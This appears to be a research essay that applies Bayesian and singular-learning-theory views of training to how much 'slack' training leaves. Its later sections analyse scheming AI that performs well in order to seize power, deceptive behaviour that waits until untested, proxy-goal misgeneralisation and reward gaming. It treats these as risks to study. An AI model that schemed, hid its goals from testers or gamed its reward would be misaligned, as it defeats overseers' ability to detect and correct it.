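Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, come closest to testing the odds formula. They trained small transformers on three synthetic tasks that involve in-context learning, where a model picks up a pattern from its current input without changing its weights.

In the simplest task, the researchers create a fixed set of D urns, each with its own proportions of several types of ball. For each training sequence, they choose one urn and draw balls from it with replacement, and the network predicts each next ball. In the linear regression task, a sequence lists inputs and noisy outputs of one of D linear functions, and the network predicts the outputs. In the classification task, a sequence lists noisy copies of items from a set of D, each with its binary label, and the network labels another noisy copy of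 one of the listed items.

Each task has a memorising solution and a generalising one. In the urn task, the memorising predictor uses the contents of all D urns to infer which urn the balls so far probably came from, and predicts accordingly. The generalising predictor uses only the distribution from which the researchers drew the urns. It adds one to the count of each type of ball so far and predicts in proportion to the totals. The memorising predictor has the lower loss on the training sequences because they come from a fixed set of urns. But it has to store D sets of proportions, while the generalising rule is equally short for any D and also works for new urns.

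The networks soon memorised the urns when there were few of them, and generalised for the whole run when there were many. When the number was in between, they first behaved like the generalising predictor and later like the memorising one, losing much of their ability to handle new urns.

### The fitted formula

Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as a Bayesian choice between the memorising predictor M and the generalising predictor G. After N training steps, their formula is

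log odds of M against G = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − log 2 × (K_M^b − K_G^b)

Here ΔL is the loss of G minus the loss of M on the training sequences. (The exponent b is the paper's β, renamed here because β already stands for the inverse temperature.) K_M and K_G are estimates of Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that implements a predictor. Nobody can compute this exactly, so the researchers compressed each predictor's code and stored data with four standard compressors and used the smallest compressed size.

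The constant γ sets how much evidence each step provides. Each step uses newly generated sequences, so the data grows in proportion to N, and an exact Bayesian learner would have α = 0. If α is positive, the evidence grows more slowly than the data.

Wurgaft and colleagues motivate α with scaling laws, in which the gap between the loss and its floor shrinks in proportion to 1/N^α. They sum this gap over all training steps and use the total, which is proportional to N^(1−α), as the effective number of examples. They call the total the loss reduced, but it measures the loss that remains above the floor, so a network that learned more slowly would count as having used more data. The exponent is therefore more convincing as an empirical description than as a consequence of scaling laws.

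The exponent b weakens the penalty for complexity. If K_M were 80,000 bits, K_G were 8,000 and b were ½, the difference between the two penalties would shrink from 72,000 bits to 193.

The formula also predicts the network's outputs as an average of the outputs of the two predictors, M and G, weighted by the probabilities implied by the log odds.

### How well the formula fits

The researchers fitted α, b and γ separately to each group of 11 training runs that differed only in D. The 72 groups had different network widths, sequence lengths and task dimensions. The researchers held back 20% of the combinations of N and D for validation.

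They scored each network from 0 (its outputs match G) to 1 (its outputs match M). The correlation between this score and the formula's probability for M was 0.99 for linear regression, 0.98 for classification and 0.99 for the urns. The formula also predicted the networks' outputs well, with a mean R² of 0.97 for regression. Without α, the formula predicted memorisation much too early, and without b it penalised complexity too heavily.

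Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of steps at which M overtakes G:

N* = [log 2 × (K_M^b − K_G^b) / (γ ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

The outer exponent is greater than 1 if α is positive, so halving the loss gap more than doubles the time to the changeover. At α = 0.5, halving the gap would quadruple the time. Adding urns increases the complexity difference, so the formula predicts that N* grows faster than linearly with D, as it did in the experiments. But with 256 and 512 urns, which required runs of 2 million and 10 million steps, the networks moved towards memorisation more slowly than predicted.

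Three parameters are few for a map covering 11 runs at many points in training. An earlier method, which fitted a separate weight to every combination of N and D, would have needed more than 900 parameters for many of these maps. But Wurgaft and colleagues chose the parameters after seeing the networks' behaviour, so the fit does not show that anyone could predict α or b in advance. In three of the groups they also multiplied the estimated code size of the generalising predictor by five, because the compressed files did not capture how readily the network memorised a few items.

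The researchers knew both candidate solutions beforehand, whereas a language model has an unknown and probably enormous number of them. The formula applies only after an initial period in which other strategies drop out. The networks were also tiny, with 64-dimensional internal representations and one attention head per layer.

These correlations are also limited evidence about extreme odds, because on a scale from 0 to 1, odds of a million to 1 are almost indistinguishable from odds of 10⁴³⁴³ to 1. The experiments test when the log odds cross zero and how quickly they change nearby, but not whether they keep growing at the same rate.

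The position also differs from the probability that a training run ends in M. A single network that blends the two predictors equally could have the same average output as a population of networks in which half memorise and half generalise, but only the population would directly show the odds that training selects one solution over the other.

The formula predicts that M's weight will eventually approach 1 if M has the lower loss, but with a constant learning rate the weight often levelled off below 1. One might expect this if SGD settled into a distribution with a fixed β, because its preference for M would then stop growing. Gradually lowering the learning rate brought some runs closer to the formula. In the linear regression task, however, this worked when the learning rate took 500 warm-up steps to reach its maximum, but not when it took 5,000. This sensitivity to warm-up length is another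 departure from the posterior.

### Extrapolating to trillions of tokens

If evidence accumulated this way during pretraining, a tiny loss gap would have much less influence than under Bayes' rule. The table shows this for the earlier example, a gap of 10⁻⁹ nats per token over ten trillion tokens, which is an extrapolation far beyond the experiments. The values of α are assumptions, and the table leaves out the complexity term.

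The result depends on the unit used to count data, because a power law discounts every unit after the first. In one column the unit is a token, with γ = 1. In the other it is a step of four million tokens, with 2.5 million steps in total and γ = 4 million so that the first step counts in full.

| α | Evidence for the better model, counting tokens (nats) | Evidence, counting steps (nats) |
|---|---|---|
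| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 2,300 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 6.3 |

At α = 0.3, the odds in favour of the better model could range from 3.5 to 1 to about 10⁵² to 1, depending on the unit. Only a measured γ could narrow this range, and a value from a network that predicts balls from urns would not carry over to a language model. So we cannot use the fitted formula to determine whether a gap of 10⁻⁹ is decisive, but it shows that a modest α could remove most of the 10,000-nat lead.

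The third premise would still hold in the limit, because N^(1−α) outgrows a fixed complexity term whenever α is below 1. But the smallest decisive gap would shrink more slowly as the data grow. With α = 0.5, a hundred times as much data would reduce it only tenfold. An exponent b below 1 would make the gap smaller, because it reduces the complexity difference that the evidence has to outweigh.

### Ridge regression before memorisation

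In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) had already used singular learning theory to explain the same kind of changeover. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on linear regression sequences generated from between one and 32,768 possible functions, or from an unlimited supply. The generalising solution here is ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large coefficients.

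For any finite set of functions, the memorising solution has the lower expected loss on the training distribution, but its predictions approach those of ridge regression as the set grows. At intermediate set sizes, the networks' loss on new functions fell and then rose, which suggests that they approached ridge regression before specialising in the functions they had seen.

To follow this change, Carroll and colleagues recorded every network's outputs on the same 512 sequences at many points in training. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the outputs vary most. The second component correlated with the difference between ridge regression and memorisation, even though they gave the analysis no information about either solution. At intermediate set sizes, the networks' paths bent towards ridge regression on the way to the memorising solution.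 However, the first two components captured only 27.5% of the variation in the outputs.

In their account, ridge regression is the simpler solution in the crossover formula, with the lower learning coefficient λ. They estimated λ for the transformers and report that the estimates support this account. Unlike the size of a compressed file, λ reflects how a transformer implements a solution. But Wurgaft and colleagues point out that λ cannot be calculated directly for the idealised predictors, so the comparison is qualitative. The comparison supports the order of the stages but does not test how the odds depend on n.

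### Polygons in a toy model

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies a network simple enough that λ can be calculated for several solutions. The network is trained to compress six numbers into two and then reconstruct all six. Only one of the six is nonzero in each example. The network assigns each number, or feature, a direction in the plane, and these directions tend to form regular polygons. A hexagon represents all six features, but a pentagon represents only five.

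The network has 18 parameters. The hexagon constrains 17 of them, because rotating the whole figure changes nothing, so its λ is 8.5. The pentagon also leaves the missing feature's three parameters free, so its λ is 7. The average squared error is 0.0687 for the pentagon and 0.0482 for the hexagon. In this model, the loss in nats is half the squared error plus a constant, so the loss gap is 0.0103. The crossover formula without its constant terms predicts that the posterior switches from the pentagon to the hexagon at roughly 1,000 examples. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior and confirmed that the main transition the theory predicts does occur.

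When Chen and colleagues trained the network with SGD, it passed through the same kinds of polygon. The loss stayed almost constant for long periods between sudden drops, and the estimate of λ jumped at each drop. They call this pattern "opposing staircases". Their Bayesian antecedent hypothesis is that a Bayesian transition between the same solutions underlies each such transition in training.

The hypothesis is one-directional and does not imply that SGD makes every transition that the posterior makes. The posterior changes only when n grows, while SGD can move between solutions on a fixed dataset by taking more steps. At a given n, SGD may still be near the pentagon even though the posterior already overwhelmingly favours the hexagon.

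SGD and the posterior could diverge further at a variant of the pentagon that outputs the average value of the missing feature instead of zero. This lowers the squared error to 0.0618 but raises λ to 8.5. The variant is then as complex as the hexagon and less accurate, so the leading terms of its free energy are higher than the hexagon's at every n. But the average gradient is zero there, so SGD could slow down nearby. If SGD paused there, that stage of training would match none of the solutions that dominate the posterior.

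### Grokking and reinforcement learning

Training can also move towards lower complexity. In the modular-addition networks of Cullen and colleagues, the memorising and generalising solutions both have nearly zero training loss, so λ determines which has the higher posterior probability. The researchers derive formulas for λ in networks that square the input to each hidden unit. For addition modulo p, each hidden unit in a typical solution adds (3p − 1)/2 to λ until λ reaches its maximum for the network, so for p = 7 each unit adds 10.

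They describe grokking as a move from a memorising basin with high λ to a generalising basin with lower λ. During training, their estimates of λ tracked the onset of generalisation. In Chen and colleagues' model, λ instead rises in steps. Both changes can lower the free energy, because it falls if either the loss or the complexity falls enough.

Free energy doesn't explain the delay, however. The dataset is fixed, so if the asymptotic formula is accurate at that sample size n, the posterior favours the generalising basin from the start of training, but SGD stays in the memorising basin for a long time. Cullen and colleagues therefore use λ to rank the basins and attribute the timing to training dynamics. They explicitly decline to equate training time with sample size.

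*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends the theory to agents that learn from rewards. Regret, the difference between an agent's expected total reward and the best achievable, takes the place of the loss. With G_n(w) as the regret estimated from n episodes, the generalised posterior is proportional to

φ(w) exp(−n G_n(w))

In the experiment, an agent in a small grid had to find a piece of cheese. In about a third of episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the other episodes it was equally likely to be anywhere. The agent first learned to move up or left with equal probability. It then learned to head for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if possible, and finally to go straight to the cheese wherever it was. Regret fell sharply at each transition while the estimate of λ rose.

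Regret is not a log-probability, so it has no natural scale in nats. Doubling every reward would double nΔG and, with an even prior, square the odds without adding information. The theory therefore allows a constant multiplier on the regret, but the data do not determine its value. Even within the Bayesian model, then, a very large number of episodes does not by itself imply very large odds.

### Gradient dynamics as a rival explanation

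Gradient descent can move from simple to complex solutions without any noise or prior. Suppose that a network has two separate pairs of weights, and that the products of the pairs should equal 1 and 0.5. If the weights in each pair start equal and the steps are very small, a product u with target s changes at the rate

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Starting from 10⁻⁶, the two products get halfway to their targets after about 6.9 and 13.1 units of time. The loss drops suddenly twice, and the network becomes more complex each time, although the dataset never changes. Chen and colleagues cite similar results for deep linear networks, which learn the strongest components of the data first. The order of the stages is therefore weak evidence that training follows the posterior.

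Stronger evidence comes from changing the training dynamics while keeping the data and the network the same. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) did this with two-layer transformers that predict sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks memorised them directly. With more, they first formed a circuit that generalises by looking up what followed earlier occurrences of the current state. Near 94 chains, some random seeds produced this circuit early, and others did not produce it within 50,000 steps.

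Gibson and colleagues attribute the boundary to competition between circuits. The circuit that predicts better early on gets more weight in the output and therefore more of the gradient, while the other circuit learns more slowly. To test this, they made the generalising circuit learn more slowly without changing what the network can compute, and the boundary moved to about twice as many chains. The exact posterior cannot explain this shift, because the intervention did not change the likelihood or the prior.

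They also sped up memorisation by telling the network which chain had produced each sequence, and this raised the boundary about tenfold. The result distinguishes less clearly between the explanations because the extra information also makes memorising simpler, so a Bayesian account would predict a shift in the same direction.

Wurgaft and colleagues' formula could probably fit a slower circuit with different parameter values. But those values would then reflect the speed of learning as well as the evidence and the solutions' complexity, so a good fit would not show that training compares posterior probabilities.

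A race between circuits could also make preferences grow far more slowly than under Bayes' rule. Suppose a network mixes predictors A and B with weights θ and 1 − θ, and a single parameter sets θ through a logistic function. If A is the true source and B is close to it, the excess loss of the mixture is about (1 − θ)²ΔL. As θ approaches 1, the gradient almost disappears. After T steps of plain gradient descent at learning rate η, the ratio of the weights is approximately

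θ / (1 − θ) ≈ 2√(η T ΔL)

once it is well above 1. This ratio grows as the square root of the number of steps, whereas the posterior odds grow exponentially with the data. With a gap of 10⁻⁹ and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, reaching 100 to 1 would take about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ steps. A Bayesian learner needs 4.6 billion tokens on average. AdamW would move the parameter faster, and a real network has many other ways to change its predictions, so the calculation illustrates a mechanism rather than estimating what happens in pretraining. It may also help explain why the weight on memorisation levelled off in Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments.

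The Bayesian formula and the circuit explanation also lead to different predictions for very large numbers of tasks. According to the formula, memorisation eventually wins whenever it has the lower loss, even if this takes an enormous number of steps. Gibson and colleagues estimate that their transformers never memorise more than about 7,000 chains, however long they train, and suggest that the memorising circuit lacks the capacity. They could not observe this limit directly, so they inferred it from how long networks generalise before they start to memorise. This time grows roughly as the inverse square of the gap between the number of chains and the limit, so going from 3,500 to 6,000 chains would multiply it by about 12.

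A capacity limit is also compatible with Bayesian learning, and testing wider networks would not easily separate the explanations. More capacity should allow more memorisation, and Wurgaft and colleagues did find more memorisation in wider networks, but their formula also accounts for this with a smaller b.

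## What the argument supports about the goals and behaviour training produces

People often argue that training is unlikely to produce a certain kind of model because it would score slightly worse than another kind. Carlsmith points out that the strength of this argument depends on how sensitive training is to small differences in score. The more slack there is, meaning the more training tolerates models that score below what they could achieve, the weaker the argument is and the less certain we should be about which kind of model will result.

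Carlsmith tentatively thinks pretraining leaves less slack than reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model generates outputs and developers adjust its weights to make highly rated outputs more likely. He also thinks developers could reduce slack by training longer and on more data, though whether more data does this depends on how the candidate models differ during training.

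### Hidden reasoning that uses up computation

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines schemers, his term for models that perform well in training in order to gain power later. He estimates a chance of about 25% that standard methods would produce one, assuming the model is goal-directed, understands how developers train it, and is somewhat more capable than humans. One argument against expecting schemers is that they need extra reasoning. A model that wants a high reward can start on the task at once, but a schemer first has to work out that doing well in training serves its other goals, and it has to keep checking whether it could escape human control.

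Carlsmith estimates how much computation the extra reasoning required for scheming would use in a network that performs fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input. Ten extra steps would use about 0.1% of the computation. Many different goals would motivate scheming, so training could settle on one that is simple to represent, which may give scheming an advantage. But Carlsmith thinks that representing a more complicated goal, such as honesty, would take at most a millionth of the parameters of a trillion-parameter model. He therefore guesses that the extra reasoning matters more, though he calls the calculation "very initial and hazy".

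To compare the two penalties in nats, suppose that a model's loss would rise by 0.0005 nats per token if it lost 1% of its computation. The extra reasoning then raises the loss by 5 × 10⁻⁵ nats per token. A million additional parameters raise the learning coefficient λ by at most 500,000, which adds at most 500,000 × log n to the free energy. The table uses that upper limit.

| Tokens on which the schemer does the extra reasoning | Cost of the extra reasoning (nats) | Cost of the more complex goal (nats) | More probable model |
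|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 50,000 | 10 million | Schemer |
| 10¹¹ | 5 million | 13 million | Schemer |
| 10¹³ | 500 million | 15 million | Non-schemer |

With these figures, the advantage switches from one model to the other at about 260 billion tokens, so the answer depends on which n applies. All ten trillion pretraining tokens count only if the model did this reasoning on every one of them. That seems unlikely, since the model would first need long-term goals and an understanding of its own training. If scheming began during fine-tuning, the relevant n would be much smaller. But a pretrained model already represents honesty and would only have to connect that concept to its behaviour. If that took a thousand parameters instead of a million, the switch would happen at about 190 million tokens.

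Carlsmith notes that a schemer might also reduce the burden of its extra reasoning by doing some of it in parallel with the task, or by storing the conclusion that it should do well in training instead of deriving it each time. But a stored conclusion would take up parameters, and SGD might strengthen it while removing the goals that led to it.

Carlsmith says that both disadvantages could easily be "in the noise" compared with other factors, such as how early developers stop training. The assumed gap of 5 × 10⁻⁵ is a thousandth of the largest difference in loss between the batch schedules of Fazla and colleagues. But the choice of stopping point or batch schedule affects schemers and non-schemers alike, so it need not change the posterior odds between them.

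*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* argues that these speed disadvantages probably don't matter for models that write long chains of thought before they answer. Its main example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning. Suppose a model like this began training already writing a short passage of scheming at the start of each chain of thought. The essay gives a 75% probability that a similar amount of training would not remove the passage, even with a mild penalty for length. It proposes this experiment but reports no result.

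One reason it gives is that the training algorithm explores poorly. It samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer begins with the scheming passage, the passage does not affect which answers score higher, so training does not push the model to drop it. A Bayesian learner would compare the model with a version that leaves the passage out, but reinforcement learning makes this comparison only if the model sometimes leaves it out by chance.

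### Behaviour that training never tests

In Carlsmith's example, developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, but only in environments where nothing else is gold. A model whose goal is to get anything gold does just as well there as one whose goal is to get gold coins. Reducing slack would eliminate models that collect fewer coins, but it could not separate these two. Developers would need to include a situation in which, say, a gold cupcake is easier to get than a coin. Carlsmith calls this "mundane adversarial training" because it uses only situations that developers can create.

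As shown earlier, if two hypotheses predict all the data equally well, their posterior odds equal their prior odds for any n. This also holds over several stages of training if each stage is a Bayesian update, because the posterior from pretraining becomes the prior for fine-tuning. If a benign hypothesis starts out three times as probable as a deceptive one and they make the same predictions throughout both stages, it is still three times as probable at the end.

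Developers could try to shift these odds by pretraining on texts about AI systems that behave well. Suppose a story describes an AI system that has 1,000 opportunities to betray its users and takes none. If a deceptive character would have a 1% chance of taking each opportunity, the story reduces the odds that the character is deceptive by a factor of about 23,000. But a deceptive character that waits until it is certain nobody is testing it would behave the same way in this story as an honest one, so the story doesn't change the odds between them.

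One response is to write stories in which AI systems operate for centuries with obvious opportunities to betray people but never do. Such stories would be evidence against all but the most patient deceivers, partly because an author who hints at a danger usually lets it happen eventually. They still could not cover situations that developers can't describe convincingly, such as an AI discovering a flaw in the safety plan that the developers missed. A network might also stop distinguishing between honest and patiently deceptive characters if the difference never affects its predictions. The data would then not determine which behaviour the network would show in untested situations.

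The characters in these stories are also not hypotheses in the sense that regions of parameter space are. If one in 1,000 AI characters in the training text betrays its users, and nothing in the text distinguishes those characters from the rest, the model with the lowest loss gives betrayal a probability of 0.1%. More data makes this estimate more accurate but does not drive it to zero. We can therefore be nearly certain which model predicts text best, and that model can still give some probability to deceptive characters.

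### Situations that training rarely tests

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies the intermediate case, in which training tests a difference only occasionally. The paper assumes that developers want an agent to pursue a true goal, but a proxy goal leads to equally good behaviour in most training situations. In its example, a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in the top-left corner of a maze, and the proxy goal is to go to that corner.

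Let α be the proportion of training situations that distinguish the goals, and scale the total reward per episode to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses no reward in the other situations and at most 1 in each distinguishing one, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. Suppose training guarantees only an average reward within ε of the best possible, where ε is a precise version of slack. If α ≤ ε, the final agent may pursue the proxy, and it can then do badly in deployment if distinguishing situations are common there. The theorem proves only that this outcome is possible and doesn't give its probability.

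More data can help a Bayesian learner here by including more situations that distinguish the two goals, as it does with rare flaws in pretraining. But if such a situation occurs once in a million episodes, a million episodes of reinforcement learning have a 37% chance of containing no example of it, and without one the two goals fit the data equally well.

Developers can make these situations more common instead of collecting more data. Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend a method in which an adversary chooses the situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner. They prove that, with an ideal adversary, an agent whose worst-case shortfall is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of optimal under any mixture of the situations considered. The method requires that developers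 can create the distinguishing situations and reward the right behaviour in them. In grid-world experiments, existing versions of the method were more robust than standard training but did not always prevent agents from pursuing the proxy.

### When the intended solution is more complex

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues imagine a training objective with a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications, where aligned behaviour is the unique minimum of the population loss. Following all the exceptions and moral distinctions may take many effective parameters. A shortcut that produces the intended behaviour in most cases could be much simpler, and the posterior may favour it until there is enough data for the lower loss of aligned behaviour to outweigh its additional complexity. Compressing a trained model to run on a phone could make the problem worse, because compression also sacrifices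 some accuracy for simplicity.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* applies the same reasoning to agents. Under this theory, a simple policy with higher regret may be the most probable one for the amount of data available, whereas people usually assume that an imperfect agent needs only more training. The paper suggests that seeking resources or control could be an example. If seeking them helps in many environments, a single policy that always does so might be simpler than a separate optimal policy for each environment.

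In the three stages of the paper's grid-world experiment, the average estimates of λ were 28, 126 and 329. If the regret of the policies in the last two stages differed by 0.01, and one unit of regret counted as one nat, the crossover formula would put the switch between them at about 250,000 episodes. With a difference of 0.001, the switch would come at about three million. These figures illustrate how strongly the result depends on the difference in regret, but they do not predict when training would switch policies, because the scale of regret is arbitrary.

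The argument that enough data yields what was specified has different implications for a language model's pretraining and fine-tuning. Pretraining specifies accurate prediction of text, much of it written by people who were mistaken, manipulative or dishonest. Ten trillion tokens can make a good predictor overwhelmingly probable without making it an assistant anyone would want. Developers specify the assistant's behaviour mostly in fine-tuning, with far fewer examples.

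Suppose the intended solution's λ is a million higher than the shortcut's. With a billion tokens, the intended solution would need a loss advantage of 0.02 nats per token, about 7,000 times what it would need with ten trillion. In fine-tuning, however, the difference in λ may be much smaller if the network can reuse concepts from pretraining. If the difference were 100, the loss advantage needed with a billion tokens would be 2 × 10⁻⁶ nats per token.

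The reward may come from a model trained on a limited number of human judgements. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* notes that such reward models can learn simple rules, such as preferring longer answers. With 100,000 comparisons between answers, a rule whose λ is 100 lower than that of an accurate standard of quality would remain more probable if its loss were higher by less than about 0.01 nats per comparison. Training the language model on this reward would amplify the error.

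### Fine-tuning as a Bayesian update

Reinforcement learning has no likelihood, but one common version still resembles Bayes' rule. It adds a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the objective as

average of r(x) − τ × KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the pretrained model's distribution over outputs, π is the new distribution, r(x) is the reward for output x, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. (The paper calls τ β, which already stands for inverse temperature here.)

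The best distribution follows from a short calculation, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives in full. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one output to another must not change the objective. This makes r(x) − τ log(π(x)/π₀(x)) the same for every output, so

π(x) is proportional to π₀(x) exp(r(x)/τ)

The pretrained model supplies the prior, and the exponential of the reward takes the place of the likelihood. For two outputs x and y,

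new odds of x against y = old odds × exp((r(x) − r(y))/τ)

Outputs with equal reward keep the odds they had before fine-tuning, just as hypotheses with equal loss do.

The number of training episodes does not appear in this formula. Developers choose τ, so more episodes can bring the model closer to the target distribution but do not make the target sharper. With τ = 0.1, a difference of 0.5 in reward changes the odds by a factor of 148, and a difference of 0.001 changes them by only 1%, however many episodes training uses.

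The formula also compares outputs, not goals or regions of parameter space. Two networks with different goals approximate the target equally well if they produce the same distribution of outputs on the training prompts. The target describes where training would end if it fully converged and the network could represent the result. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain some regularities in actual fine-tuning, such as the average reward rising roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the pretrained model.

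*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that in practice, explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a given distance from where it started. When developers limit the update by stopping early, the path training takes matters more than the formula's optimum.

Without the KL penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the outputs with the highest reward, so any difference in reward is decisive, however small. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this collapse to the objective itself, and argues that a KL penalty only counteracts it and needs careful tuning.

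Even when the optimum is to always produce the best output, a training run of realistic length may end far from it. Suppose a single parameter sets the odds between two outputs that start out equally likely and whose rewards differ by 0.001. After 10,000 steps of gradient ascent on the average reward with a learning rate of 0.1, the odds in favour of the better output are only about 1.3 to 1. Once the odds are large, they grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps instead of exponentially.

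### Expecting little slack or a lot

People who expect little slack argue that SGD is more likely to select whichever of two policies would get the lower loss. The Bayesian calculation supports this for pretraining when a flaw affects the prediction of ordinary text, fixing it adds little complexity, and gradient steps can reach the fix. It supports the argument much less for differences in fine-tuning rewards, and not at all for goals that lead to the same behaviour throughout training.

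Those who expect a lot of slack can point to evolution, which has left humans much less focused on reproduction than they could be. Carlsmith considers this analogy but notes that selection might look stricter if it continued for much longer. He also mentions that many people would refuse to enter a machine that gave them constant pleasure, even though the brain's reward system reinforces pleasure.

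The optimism in *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* depends partly on slack. If reinforcement learning changes a model only a little, the model's reasoning stays close to the human reasoning it learned in pretraining. The essay treats that human reasoning as mostly benign, because people who try hard at mathematics problems are rarely doing so as part of a plan to seize power. For the first AI systems that can speed up alignment research tenfold, the essay lowers the estimated probability of scheming from about 25% to about 15%.

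A few megabytes of a reasoning model's transcripts are enough to teach a base model to reason in the same way, which the essay cites as evidence that the change is small. Teaching it to try hard and use what it already knows would probably take only a few kilobytes. But even one kilobyte corresponds to about 5,500 nats, enough to overcome prior odds of 10²⁴⁰⁰ to 1, so the small amount of information does not by itself rule out scheming. The argument also depends on the claim that rewards do not favour scheming in particular. The essay's defence of this claim is that current models cannot easily guess how developers will grade them, so it is more efficient for SGD to reinforce the right kind of effort directly.

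A co-author of a study of scheming in OpenAI models disputed part of this in the comments. In that study, a model reasoned explicitly and at length about what the reward might be, and did so more as training continued. The essay's author replied that those environments put pressure on the model to break rules, and limited the claim to ordinary training environments. The co-author thought that current models lack hidden long-term goals mainly because developers do not yet often train them on long tasks. If so, the starting point from pretraining may be less of a safeguard once such training becomes common.

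Carlsmith leans towards preferring less slack, because it gives developers more confidence about what kind of model they will get. Less slack can also make training less safe, since human raters sometimes reward dishonest or manipulative answers, and stricter training would select for these more reliably. But he considers it wishful thinking to rely on slack to produce an aligned model despite these flawed rewards, because a model that can depart from the highest-reward behaviour won't necessarily depart towards honesty. He allows that honesty might be a simpler or more natural policy, in which case the prior would favour it.
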